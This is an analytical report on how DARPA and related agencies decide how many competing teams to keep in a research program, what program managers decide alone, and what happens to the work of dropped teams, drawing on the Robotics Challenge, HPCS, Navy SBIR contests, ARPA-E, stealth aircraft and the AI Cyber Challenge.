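DARPA would have made a wrongful cut, as defined above, if it had excluded every team below eighth place. KAIST missed the top eight by one point out of 32. If a team's score typically varied by three points from one weekend to another, a team that was truly one point better than its rival would still finish behind it 41% of the time, so a cut at that place in the ranking would have been close to random.

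Cutting KAIST after the Trials would also have done little harm. IHMC would have won with the same score and a slightly slower time, and DARPA would still have seen two robots complete the course. KAIST's win shows that the Trials could be a very poor guide to how an individual team would do in the Finals.

#### How well the Trials predicted the Finals

A *rank correlation* between two orderings is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For the 12 teams in both events, the correlation is 0.60. Without KAIST it is 0.84, so the other 11 teams finished in a similar order both times. Twelve teams are too few for a precise estimate, so 0.60 is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong one.

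Several other factors affected the figure. Most of the higher-ranked teams could get up to $1 million from DARPA between the two events, which probably helped them stay ahead and made the Trials look more predictive than they were. SCHAFT, the team that might have done most to confirm the ranking, left the competition. Some of the other teams changed between the events. WPI joined forces with Carnegie Mellon, and DRC-Hubo competed from a different university. After THOR's leader changed universities, part of the group became a separate team, VALOR, which scored no points in the Finals.

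The test had changed as well. At the Trials, teams had half an hour for each task and could reset the robot between tasks. Cables supplied power, and operators were in constant contact. In the Finals, the robots had an hour for the whole course, carried their own power and worked over a deliberately poor connection. KAIST had earned half its Trials points on the ladder, where it got full marks, and none on the debris, door or wall. By 2015 its robot could switch from walking to rolling on wheels. Robohub notes that most of the best performers in the Finals used robots that could change shape in this way or weren't humanoid. Falls ended many other robots' runs, and the Trials had only partly measured that risk because they split the work into separate tasks and allowed resets.

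#### How many DARPA should have kept

A cut by rank would have had to keep 11 of the 16 teams to be sure of including KAIST, because three teams tied for ninth. Keeping every team within a set margin of the leader would have worked no better, because KAIST was 19 points behind SCHAFT. Leaving the Finals open to unfunded teams solved the problem at almost no cost. Open entry had also let in Stanford, the newcomer that won the 2005 desert race.

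SCHAFT's departure is a separate reason to keep several teams. The leader of a public contest is an obvious target for a buyer, and if it leaves after being bought, an agency that has dropped the other teams has none left. If each team has a 10% chance of leaving before the next phase, keeping two instead of one reduces the risk of losing everyone from 10% to 1%. This assumes the departures are independent, which they wouldn't be if one buyer or market boom could lead both to leave.

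### Cutting supercomputer makers from five to two

Keeping one more robotics team would have cost DARPA at most $1 million, while keeping one more company in the last phase of its High Productivity Computing Systems program (HPCS) would have cost about $250 million. Through HPCS, DARPA wanted to get a new generation of supercomputers by about 2010 that would be easier to program as well as faster.

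| Phase | Planned length | Companies | DARPA funding per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 2002 | 12 months | Cray, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Silicon Graphics, Sun | About $3 million |
| 2, from 2003 | 36 months | Cray, IBM, Sun | $43.1 million, $53.3 million, $49.7 million |
| 3, from 2006 | 48 months | Cray, IBM | $250 million, $244 million |

Accounts of the first phase differ slightly. DARPA (2002) named four companies when it announced the contracts and did not include Hewlett-Packard. DARPA's later history, *High-productivity computing*, lists five companies and gives them 18 months instead of 12. Nextgov's *DARPA awards pacts to juice computing* also reports that the three companies in the second phase came from an original five.

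The first phase produced concept studies and ways of measuring productivity, which the field lacked. DARPA planned to end the second phase with demonstrations of the riskiest technologies and a preliminary design review of each system (DARPA, 2003). In SPRINT, DARPA chose Bell over Aurora at about this point in the design process, but here it kept two companies. Nextgov's *DARPA taps IBM and Cray to build super supercomputers* reports that each was to deliver a prototype by 2010 that could sustain two petaflops, or two million billion calculations per second.

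Sun received about $53 million over two phases before it was dropped, and the two companies dropped after the first phase received about $6 million between them. Dropped teams therefore accounted for 9% of the roughly $655 million spent. The share was low because the cost per company rose steeply with each phase. A company in the second phase cost about 16 times as much as one in the first, and a company in the third cost five times as much as one in the second.

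The 9% spent on dropped companies leaves out most of what DARPA spent on redundancy. DARPA also paid a second company almost $250 million throughout the last phase, over four times what it spent on all the dropped companies. If DARPA needed only Cray, 55% of the money went to other companies. The share spent on dropped teams is a fair measure of redundancy only when a program ends with one team.

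#### What the last two companies delivered

IBM's design became the Power 775 supercomputer, which the company had agreed to supply for Blue Waters, a University of Illinois machine funded mainly by the National Science Foundation. In August 2011 IBM withdrew from that contract because the machine required more money and technical support than IBM had expected. The university turned to Cray, which built Blue Waters from an existing product line. Cray began selling its own HPCS design, the XC30, in late 2012.

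IBM's withdrawal shows that a design can pass two competitive cuts and still be too expensive to sell. DARPA's reviews were better suited to testing whether the machine would work than whether a supplier could afford to build it at the agreed price. Keeping two companies in the last phase gave some protection against this risk. If DARPA had kept only IBM, Cray might have had less money and fewer engineers for large machines by 2011, and the university would have had a weaker alternative. But Cray was already an established supplier, so it might have been able to take over Blue Waters without DARPA's help.

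A third company in that phase would be hard to justify. Sun would have cost about another $250 million and would have had to offer something neither Cray nor IBM could. At this stage, an agency keeps more than one company mainly in case a supplier fails. The chance of finding a better design matters less, because each company has already worked on its approach for four years.

### What 2,875 Navy contests suggest

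A single program can show what went right or wrong, but not how many teams to keep in general. The best quantitative evidence comes from the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies pay small companies for research. The US military runs its part of the program as a series of small contests, each for a specific product. Companies test feasibility in Phase I, build a prototype in Phase II and may win a contract to develop or deliver the product in Phase III.

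In *Understanding the Incentives for Small Businesses to Participate in the Acquisition Process*, Bhattacharya (2020) examined 2,875 Navy contests from 2000 to 2012.

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical contract | About $70,000 | $803,000 on average | $8.77 million on average |
| Contests with no company | – | 17% | 91% |
| Contests with one company | 13% | 61% | 9% |
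| Contests with two | 42% | 19% | – |
| Contests with three or more | 45% | 3% | – |

The Navy usually cut from two or three companies to one after spending only about $70,000 on each. Fewer than a quarter of contests still had competition in Phase II. The average Phase II contract cost more than ten times as much as the average Phase I contract, so cutting early saved a lot of money.

Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, modeled how much effort companies make at each stage and estimated the model from the contract data. He found that the outcome of Phase II was much more uncertain than the outcome of Phase I. The Navy was therefore choosing when most of what would determine a project's success was still unknown.

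He then used the model to simulate other designs. His measure of success was *social surplus*, the value of the innovation minus the costs of research and delivery, whoever pays them. Microeconomic Insights, which published his summary of the study, gives these results:

| Change | Effect on social surplus |
|---|---|
| Give the winner a somewhat larger share of the gains | +11% |
| Merge Phases I and II | +23% |
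| Admit more companies to the later phases | +25% |
| Make companies share Phase I breakthroughs with rivals | +47% |
| Adopt the best possible design | Almost +100% |

More competition late in the contest raised the surplus, as expected if most of the uncertainty lies in Phase II. Merging the first two phases raised it almost as much, presumably in part because merging removes the early cut. Sharing raised it more than either change, which supports DARPA's requirement that PINPOINT teams exchange data in the first phase.

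The Pentagon itself would lose from these changes, because it pays for the research contracts while the companies keep about half of the surplus they generate. For each extra company in Phase II, the Pentagon pays the full contract, but much of the benefit goes to the eventual supplier. If it cared only about its own return, it would want about half as much competition as it has now. So an agency that wants the best value for its own budget should keep fewer companies than one that counts benefits to everyone.

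The raw data are consistent with the model but are weaker evidence. Among contests that reached Phase II, the chance of reaching Phase III was about 8 percentage points higher for each additional company in Phase II, after adjusting for the topic, the year and other factors. The average chance was only about 11%. The extra attempts may have helped, or the Navy may have kept more companies where it most wanted the product.

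The Navy never varied the number of companies at random, so the simulation results depend on the model's assumption that companies choose their effort to maximize expected profit. The contests were also small. Results from $800,000 prototypes support keeping two or three teams while each is cheap, but they don't show whether to keep two in a phase that costs $250 million per team.

### Do short deadlines drive universities away?

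Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, made wide use of go/no-go reviews with set deadlines. David Patterson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, became the best-known critic of this practice. In 2005 he and Edward Lazowska of the University of Washington wrote in the journal *Science* that reviews every 12 to 18 months discouraged university researchers from taking part. The House Committee on Science reprinted their editorial in the record of its hearing *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005).

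Patterson made the point more strongly four years later, calling it "absurd" to think that anyone could judge research in 12 to 18 months, according to insideHPC's *Patterson says erasing Tether's DARPA legacy vital to Nation's future IT leadership* (2009). He also wrote that Tether would cancel a whole program when teams missed their milestones. If so, funding several teams gave little protection against failure.

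Others seem to have shared his concern. The Computing Research Association's *Defense Science Board on the Impact of Changes to DARPA IT R&D* (2005) reports that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, listed shorter funding periods of 18 to 24 months among the changes that limited university participation. Stephen Keckler of the University of Texas at Austin, who co-led a DARPA project on a new kind of processor, told IEEE Spectrum in *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* that having to renew the money every two years gave a university "a very short horizon". His project did survive its reviews, however, and was supporting 30 researchers at the time.

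Frequent reviews also increase the risk of cutting a good team. A good team with a 90% chance of passing each review has only a 59% chance of passing five in a row. A company that is cut can move its engineers to other work, but a professor who has taken on doctoral students for five years has fewer options. Universities therefore have more reason than companies to avoid programs with frequent reviews, even if their teams are just as likely to pass.

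#### DARPA's reply

The critics' main statistic was a 43% drop in DARPA's funding for computer science at universities, from $214 million in fiscal year 2001 to $123 million in 2004, while its total spending on the field rose slightly. Tether told the House committee that DARPA had not turned away from long-term work. He said that its budget for basic research had tripled since 1999 and that much computer science now took place within multidisciplinary projects.

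DARPA also explained where the money had gone. University funding for high-performance computing fell from $67 million to $14 million as that effort moved from research to building machines, and most of the money went to companies such as Cray, IBM and Sun. Funding for computer security research fell by $16 million as DARPA classified more of the work, and funding for intelligent software fell by about $20 million as projects matured. Congress canceled another program that had paid universities about $11 million a year.

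These items add up to about $100 million, more than the whole decline, and none of them involves a review deadline. The figures also overstate the drop because they leave out universities that worked as subcontractors. IEEE Spectrum reports that counting subcontracts and classified work reduces the fall in university funding between 2002 and 2004 from 41% to 25%.

DARPA's explanation is convincing about the programs that shrank, but it doesn't explain why new university projects didn't replace them. Short deadlines could be one reason, though nobody seems to have counted the researchers who decided not to apply because of them. DARPA changed other rules in the same years, including restrictions on foreign students and requirements that universities work under a large company, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of the reviews.

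For *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs interviewed about 50 people at DARPA, in industry and at universities. She found that the reviews under Tether typically came after only six to nine months, even sooner than Patterson had said in his complaint. But they resembled DARPA's practice in the 1970s, when its director George Heilmeier demanded milestones and "mid-term exams". She doubts that the academics' alarm was justified, because DARPA has repeatedly changed its focus and rules and remained effective.

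Her history weakens the claim that short reviews ruined the agency, but Patterson's narrower argument about evidence still stands. One reader attacked his 2009 article on insideHPC for lacking data, but agreed that people had recognized DARPA's greatest successes only in hindsight, not in their first few years. If that is true, a review after nine months can show whether a team is doing the work it promised, but gives little evidence of whether the idea will matter.

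An agency can separate these two purposes by checking progress every few months, helping teams that are behind and stopping only those that are plainly not doing the work, then choosing between approaches once their results can be compared. Patterson himself accepted this kind of review. When DARPA turned down one of his proposals, he founded a laboratory with five years of funding from Google, Microsoft and Sun, and planned to assess its progress after three years.

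## What the program manager decides alone

When a team is behind at the end of a phase, the program manager can keep it, drop it, change its milestones, move money between teams, merge two efforts, bring in a newcomer or recommend ending the program. In the speech program, ARPA merged two efforts by having SDC and SRI work together. In the Robotics Challenge, DARPA gave SCHAFT's unused money to two teams that had missed the cut.

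Steve Welby, then deputy director of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, said that new managers were often willing to redirect their predecessors' work and that the agency would cut any failing program or contractor. He was speaking at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005).

The stealth aircraft program of the 1970s is the best example of adding a newcomer. Cheney and Van Atta recount in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* that program manager Ken Perko asked aircraft companies how to build a plane that radar could barely detect. DARPA then paid several of them for studies. It had not invited Lockheed because it did not consider the company active in tactical aircraft. Lockheed heard about the project and asked to join without pay, and DARPA's director, George Heilmeier, agreed. By the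 summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Lockheed won the single contract for the next phase, its prototypes flew in 1977, and the Air Force received the first F-117A stealth fighter in 1981.

The officials running the program had overlooked the eventual winner. Their mistake was easy to correct because the agency could admit a company late. But the director, not those officials, decided to admit it, and only a company that could afford to work without pay could have joined this way.

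### Who has to agree

Formally, the program manager decides little alone. Under DARPA's *Guide to Broad Agency Announcements and Research Announcements* (2023), managers recommend proposals based on reviewers' evaluations, technical advice and their "own independent judgment". The office director then checks that the recommendations fit the agency's needs and that the review followed the rules. If any award is likely to exceed $2 million, at least three government employees must review every proposal. For smaller awards, the manager may be the only reviewer if the office director approves.

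The manager shapes the decision well before making a recommendation, by writing the call, picking the reviewers, and deciding which bidders to encourage after reading their abstracts. Because the manager picks the reviewers, they are a weaker check than reviewers chosen by someone else.

The contracting officer, who handles the legal side of an award, limits how much a manager can help a favored team. Once proposals arrive, all contact with bidders goes through this officer, who must attend every meeting and call. The manager may not advise a bidder on how to revise a proposal or pass one bidder's technical solution to another.

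DARPA also has rules on conflicts of interest, which matter because its managers soon return to the industries and universities they funded. A manager on loan from Stanford University, for example, cannot review a Stanford proposal or run the resulting project. A second manager takes over and presents that proposal to the office director, who must decide on it before hearing the first manager's views on the other proposals. For a year after leaving, managers may not take paid work from a company if they reviewed its proposal and it won more than $10 million in a competition they ran.

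Most of these rules concern the choice among proposals. DARPA tells managers to consider, before publishing the call, how they will decide which teams continue to later phases. How much review a later cut gets probably depends on the contract. PINPOINT requires new proposals for its second phase, and reviewers have to evaluate them, but exercising an option, as in SPRINT, involves no new proposal.

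The program's milestones are another check on the manager. Welby said they were effectively a contract between the manager and the agency director, so a director can ask why a team that missed one is still in the program. DARPA also encourages managers to have government laboratories or federally funded research centers verify results independently, which makes it harder for a manager to overrate a favorite's results. But the manager assembles the government team these testers belong to and decides how much weight to give their findings.

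### What a dropped team can do

A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Two cases from other military programs suggest that this remedy is limited.

Front End Analytics, a small company in Boston, protested when the Air Force declined to fund its proposal for the second phase of a research program because the proposal did not, in the Air Force's view, address the topics listed in the call. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that conclusion reasonable and denied the protest. A company that protests such a decision has to show that the agency's judgment was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that its proposal was good.

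The second case involved a three-phase Army competition that offered cash prizes in its early phases. When a Virginia company called ARiA protested, the Army argued that GAO had no authority to hear the protest. GAO disagreed, because companies had to succeed in the early phases before they could compete for a contract. But it dismissed the protest because ARiA had waited too long to challenge the terms of the competition and its other complaints were not valid grounds for one. So a team may be able to challenge an early cut if the contest leads to a contract, but it has to object to unfair rules before it knows whether they will hurt it.

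Teams working under other transaction agreements have even less recourse. GAO's authority covers procurement contracts, so it generally does not review awards of other transactions, grants or cooperative agreements. It will, however, consider whether the agency was entitled to use an other transaction. A dropped team may also hesitate to start a dispute if it hopes the agency will fund it again.

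### How ARPA-E's managers used their freedom

DARPA rarely opens its internal records to researchers. When Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), they knew of only two scholars who had been given access to its archives. The best figures come instead from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which Congress authorized in 2007 and modeled on DARPA. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analyzed ARPA-E's project records for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

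ARPA-E's program managers, called program directors, meet each team at least once a quarter and rate its progress as green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (has missed major milestones and may not recover). Over all quarters, 55% of ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red.

Managers changed projects often but rarely ended them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had such changes about once a year or more. The true figures are higher, because the database often omitted changes to a milestone's target or due date. On average, managers added $200,000 to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule. They ended 25 of 440 completed projects (6%) early. Elsewhere the National Academies count only 234 completed projects, which would make the share 11%.

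All but three of the terminated projects were rated red at the end. Still, 34% of red ratings improved by the next quarter, and some projects with several consecutive red quarters recovered and ran to full term. A fixed rule to stop any project after two red quarters would have ended those projects.

Red ratings are less useful for predicting termination than they appear, because the manager who gives the rating also recommends whether to stop. A project's last red rating before termination may reflect a decision the manager had already made. Managers can also improve a rating by easing a milestone. The 34% recovery rate covers only projects that managers allowed to continue, because terminated projects receive no rating the next quarter.

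Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that managers changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budgets or schedules were cut were less likely to produce early results than uncut projects of about the same final size. Managers may have correctly identified weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have made early results less likely.

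### Projects chosen against the reviewers' scores

DARPA does not ask outside experts to score proposals. ARPA-E does, but its managers can disregard the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) could therefore compare the managers' choices with those the reviewers would have made. Their paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, covers 1,216 proposals and 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million.

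If a program funded nine proposals, the researchers treated the nine with the highest average scores as the reviewers' choice and called any funded project outside that group "promoted". By this measure, 55% of the completed projects were promoted. If managers had ignored the scores entirely, the share would have been about 69%, so the reviews had some influence, but not much.

An additional point on the reviewers' five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of funding by 19 percentage points. Managers were particularly drawn to proposals with one enthusiastic reviewer. When the researchers considered the highest and lowest scores together, the highest predicted funding and the lowest made almost no difference. If one of three reviewers called a proposal "creative", its chance of funding was about 13 percentage points higher than that of a proposal with the same average score whose reviewers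 didn't use the word. The researchers tested 15 words, however, so this result could be due to chance.

The table compares the early results of promoted projects with those of the other funded projects. The researchers adjusted for the program, the size of the initial award and the type of organization. The margin of error is about two standard errors.

| Result by early 2016 | All projects | Promoted compared with others (percentage points) | Margin of error |
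|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 | ±15 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 | ±23 |
| Market activity, such as private funding or a product | 32% | +3 | ±17 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4 | ±14 |

The promoted projects did about as well as the others, though the true difference in patent applications could be 20 percentage points in either direction. When the researchers instead ranked proposals by their lowest score, the promoted projects were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. That may mean a harsh reviewer sometimes sees a real problem, but this was the clearer of only two differences found in 15 comparisons.

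Even a precise finding of no difference would not prove that the managers had chosen well, because the same result would appear if the scores predicted little and the managers had picked at random among the lower-scoring proposals. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how the rejected high-scoring proposals would have turned out, but ARPA-E never funded them.

Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports on a study of clean energy startups. Those that received ARPA-E awards went on to patent at twice the rate of the others, but they were no more likely to succeed as businesses than startups funded by another Energy Department office or the other startups in the study.

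### How far these results apply to DARPA

Both agencies hire technical experts as managers for short terms and give them similar freedom, so DARPA's managers plausibly also choose many proposals that a panel would reject. They may do so more often, because they have no outside scores.

The ARPA-E findings on stopping projects are harder to apply to DARPA's downselections. ARPA-E ended at most 11% of projects early, while DARPA dropped three of SPRINT's four companies. ARPA-E's managers were usually deciding whether a project was still worth finishing. In a downselection, a manager may have to drop a team that is doing well because another is doing better, and the ARPA-E studies barely cover that decision.

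Because the two agencies fund projects differently, DARPA's managers also have more to gain than ARPA-E's by stopping a team, and a mistaken cut does more harm. DARPA pays for its programs year by year, and later phases can cost hundreds of millions of dollars per team. ARPA-E's awards averaged $2.3 million, and the agency set aside the full cost of each project in the first year because it feared losing its budget.

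The evidence also comes from a small, connected group of researchers. Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to the National Academies' committee, Azoulay and Fuchs were members of it, and Kearney invests for a firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E. These ties do not make the numbers wrong, but no independent group appears to have repeated the analysis.

### Managers as go-betweens

Choosing teams is only part of a manager's work. Fuchs argued in 2010 that managers influence technology mainly by connecting people. According to Azoulay and colleagues, she described managers who ask military officers what they need, bring scientists together to suggest solutions, and fund several groups working on a common theme. The groups present their results to one another every quarter. One manager told her that the job was to bring together "communities" that "don't naturally talk". Fuchs called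 this *embedded network governance*, meaning that the manager steers a field from inside its social network instead of giving orders from above.

One later study supports part of this account. It found that MIT researchers were more likely to form new collaborations when DARPA funded them than when other agencies did, though DARPA may also have funded people who were already more inclined to collaborate.

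Acting as a go-between helps a manager use gentler alternatives to cutting a team. A manager who knows what every team is doing can see that one has the sensor another lacks and suggest that they merge. But this works poorly when teams are competing for a single place, because they will stop confiding in a manager they suspect of passing on their ideas. DARPA's rules also forbid managers to share one bidder's solution with another during a competition, so if a program asks for new proposals between phases, the manager has to stop acting as a go-between when that competition begins.

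Azoulay and colleagues argue that giving managers this much authority suits only some problems. The research must serve a mission with goals that officials can measure. The technology should already exist but be little explored, with room for rapid improvement. Private companies should also face obstacles to developing it alone, as they do in energy and defense. By these tests, the model is a poor fit for particle physics, which has no practical goal, or for steadily improving a mature product. The pharmaceutical industry needs the model less, because large firms routinely buy promising drugs from small ones.

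They also suggest that the model's parts work best together, so an agency that copies the managers' freedom to choose projects but not their close supervision of those projects may be disappointed. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

### How much freedom managers should have

The usual argument for giving program managers discretion is speed. DARPA expects reviewers to finish within about two weeks, and Azoulay and colleagues report that flexible contracts let managers fund researchers "practically overnight". The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends letting program officers at other agencies make funding decisions. It reports that the National Science Foundation used fast grants to respond to COVID-19 sooner than the National Institutes of Health did. Speed matters less at the end of a phase, since the agency knows the decision date months in advance.

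A manager can also use knowledge that isn't reflected in the reviewers' scores. ARPA-E's reviewers typically read about six proposals each, so they could not tell whether a proposal would add variety to a program. The manager sees every proposal and can choose approaches that are unlikely to fail together. Managers may also know which reviewers always score harshly.

Evidence on whether expert judgment beats scores is mixed. In one experiment cited by the National Academies, reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which is a serious fault in an agency looking for breakthroughs. They were also harsher on proposals close to their own field, a bias that an expert manager could share. At the National Institutes of Health, funded projects with a peer-review score one standard deviation worse received 15% fewer citations, though a follow-up study found that scores predicted results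 only for the very best proposals. In a study of hiring, people managers hired despite low test scores left their jobs sooner than those who had scored higher.

Favoritism is an obvious danger, but it is hard to measure. DARPA's conflict rules deal well with employers, investments and relatives, but they can do little about a manager who prefers people trained in the same school of thought. When Robert Taylor chose the builders of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, he passed over Raytheon for a team that included BBN, which he considered a better "cultural fit". This may have been excellent judgment, since the network succeeded, but a manager rewarding friends could also cite cultural fit.

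Managers may also become attached to their own ideas, since they often design the program, pick its teams and judge the results. Welby said that past spending did not influence DARPA's decisions to start new programs. ARPA-E's records show that its managers react to poor performance but extend projects more than they shorten them. The extensions could reflect patience with difficult research or reluctance to admit a mistake, and the averages cannot show which.

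Another worry is that managers leave before their programs end. At ARPA-E, 70% of projects had at least one change of manager. The National Academies found no link between these changes and early termination or a project's final rating. Projects that changed managers were more likely to file a patent application, but this may be because extended projects had more time for both. Turnover can help with cuts, because a new manager has less reason to defend the original choice of teams. But it also weakens accountability, because the manager who made a cut has often left by the time anyone can tell whether it was right.

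The strongest objection is that outsiders cannot check these decisions. DARPA has good reason to protect proposals and reviews, which contain trade secrets, but this prevents anyone outside the agency from comparing the teams it dropped with those it kept. Researchers could study ARPA-E's system only because that agency kept scores from outside reviewers, which its managers were free to overrule.

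DARPA could do something similar at each cut without taking the decision away from the manager. Before the interim test, the manager would write down which results would lead to which choice. After the test, the manager could depart from that plan but would have to give the office director a written reason. Over many programs, the agency could then check whether decisions that departed from the plan turned out better than those that followed it. A written plan is more useful at the end of a phase than at the start of a program, because by then the teams have produced measurable results.

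## What happens to the ideas of teams that are dropped

When DARPA drops a team, the team still has designs, test results, software and people who know what they tried and why it failed. If the remaining teams or a later program can use some of this, the agency recovers part of what it spent. Otherwise, it has paid only for a better chance of picking a good winner. The share of spending that went to dropped teams doesn't account for this reuse, so it can make a program look more wasteful than it was.

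### How the knowledge gets out

The simplest way for teams to share ideas is a meeting of all the teams, like the quarterly ones Fuchs described. A team can pass on much of what it has learned there before any team is dropped, though rivals are more willing to present measurements and failures than designs.

DARPA can also supply tools that every team uses. In the Robotics Challenge, it provided a simulator based on Gazebo, an open-source program that roboticists outside the contest could use too. Shared test data let a later team compare its results with those of a team that no longer exists.

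Contracts may give the government rights in a dropped team's results. Under ordinary defense contracts, these rights depend mainly on who paid for the work. If the government paid for all of it, officials may pass the technical data to anyone, including a rival. If the company shared the cost, then for the first five years other companies can usually use the data only for government work. If the company paid for everything, the data mostly stay inside the government. The company normally keeps its patents, subject to a government license. The government keeps its rights after it drops a team, but it can make little use of them if the contract never required the team to deliver its data.

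Much of what a team knows is never written down and spreads only when people move to other teams. After the Robotics Challenge Trials, WPI's team joined Carnegie Mellon's. DARPA can't count on such moves, because engineers from a dropped team may prefer to leave the field. After its stealth competition, DARPA used a later contract, which keeps a whole team together. After the AI Cyber Challenge, it used publication, which lets strangers build on a team's work.

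### The cost of sharing early

Sharing during a phase saves teams from repeating one another's mistakes, but it also lets them copy whoever is ahead. Suppose five independent battery teams begin to share their designs, and the correlation among their results rises from 0 to 0.5. The expected advantage of the best team over an average one then falls from 1.16 to 0.82 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 50 watt-hours per kilogram, sharing raises the expected best result only if it improves the average team's result by more than 17 watt-hours per kilogram. With two teams, the required improvement is only 8, because there is less variety to lose.

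Complete secrecy would avoid this loss, but several teams might then try the same unworkable approach. The rule for PINPOINT's first phase is a compromise in which teams exchange data but can protect their own designs.

After the last cut, copying does much less harm, because the agency has already chosen from a varied field. A program can therefore keep designs secret until then and share them afterwards. But by that time the agency has stopped paying the dropped teams, and they have little reason to explain their work unless their contracts already provide for it.

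### Stealth aircraft: a second contract for the loser

In the stealth competition, DARPA asked five aircraft companies how small a radar signature a plane would need to go undetected at a useful range, and whether they could build one. By January 1975 the agency had narrowed the five to McDonnell Douglas and Northrop, according to DARPA's *Stealth*. Lockheed then joined the competition under a $1 contract, after the CIA allowed it to discuss a secret spy plane it had built.

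McDonnell Douglas was the first to work out what seemed to be the right signature, but it couldn't design an aircraft that achieved it. DARPA adopted the company's figures as the program's goal, but dropped the company and continued with Lockheed and Northrop. Sharing a target carries little risk of making designs more alike, because each team still has to work out how to reach it.

DARPA paid the two remaining companies to build one-third-scale and full-scale models, which it mounted on poles at a radar test range in 1976. Lockheed won this contest, which DARPA's *50 Years of Bridging the Gap* calls the "Pole Off", and built two flying demonstrators under the name Have Blue. The demonstrators had flat facets because the computer program that predicted radar reflections could calculate in only two dimensions.

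Northrop's John Cashen later complained that the scoring was "all geared to the Lockheed design", in an interview quoted in the online forum thread *SENIOR PROM and ACM*. He said that Northrop's model did better across a wide range of radar frequencies, especially at long wavelengths, but that the scoring gave this little weight. Cashen worked for the losing side, so his account isn't neutral. Still, a test of models for a small combat aircraft plausibly missed strengths that would matter in other aircraft, such as better performance at the long wavelengths many early-warning radars use.

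DARPA kept Northrop's group together. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The (Tacit) Blue Whale*, DARPA officials asked the company whether stealth could work for a reconnaissance aircraft. Northrop then received a contract, without competition, for the aircraft that became Tacit Blue. DARPA's *Tacit Blue* gives the date as 1976, but the agency's general history of stealth gives 1977.

Unlike Lockheed's aircraft, Tacit Blue had to carry a large radar and monitor a battlefield for long periods without being detected, so Northrop designed the airframe around the radar. It was the first aircraft to achieve a low radar signature with curved surfaces, which also reduced drag and increased speed and endurance. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop Tacit Blue*, those surfaces "greatly influenced later aircraft like the B-2". The radar work contributed to Joint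 STARS, an aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground.

In 1981 Northrop beat Lockheed for the contract to build the B-2 bomber. If DARPA had stopped funding Northrop in 1976, Lockheed would probably have been the only company with recent experience of designing a complete stealth aircraft, and the Air Force would have had less choice. Lockheed might have developed curved designs itself as computers improved, so the B-2 doesn't prove Tacit Blue was indispensable. But the losing team clearly had valuable skills that the pole test didn't reward. Because the work was secret, DARPA could not have preserved those skills by publishing Northrop's results.

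### The AI Cyber Challenge: publishing every finalist's work

The AI Cyber Challenge was a prize competition that DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Such a system has to produce an input that triggers a flaw, to prove the flaw is real, and then a patch that removes it without breaking the program.

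DARPA offered up to seven small businesses $1 million each based on written concepts. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and DARPA advanced seven and awarded them $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). Only the seven highest-ranked teams could advance, and each had to outperform publicly available tools.

The table gives the results of the August 2025 final. The descriptions and scores come from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include members of several finalist teams and a company that helped run the contest. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail.

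| Team | Approach | Final score | Semifinal and final prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Several independent flaw finders, eight patching agents | 392.8 | $6 million |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed workflows with mid-tier language models | 219.4 | $5 million |
| Theori | AI agents that investigate suspected flaws | 210.7 | $3.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 23 separate language-model strategies | 153.7 | $2 million |
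| Shellphish | 53 components covering the widest range of techniques | 135.9 | $2 million |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly conventional fuzzing and program analysis | 105.0 | $2 million |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzing and several language models under one task manager | 9.6 | $2 million |

The teams' approaches differed widely, perhaps partly because teams that shared technical approaches risked disqualification under DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024). This secrecy also led to duplicated work. For *OSS-CRS* (2026), Chin, Kim and colleagues examined the code of all seven finalists and found that each had separately built much the same supporting software, such as tools to track spending on language models and to test patches. DARPA could have supplied this software without making the teams' search methods any more alike.

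In the semifinal, a system that was good at patching but poor at finding flaws was at a disadvantage. In the final, DARPA checked each patch against the proofs that all seven teams had submitted, so a team could get credit for repairing a flaw it had failed to trigger.

#### What the systems found

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real software. Together, the systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). No single system came close to finding them all. Theori's found 34 flaws, according to TechNode Global's *Theori receives $1.5M prize at DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

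The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27, but the affected projects don't consider some of these to be security problems.

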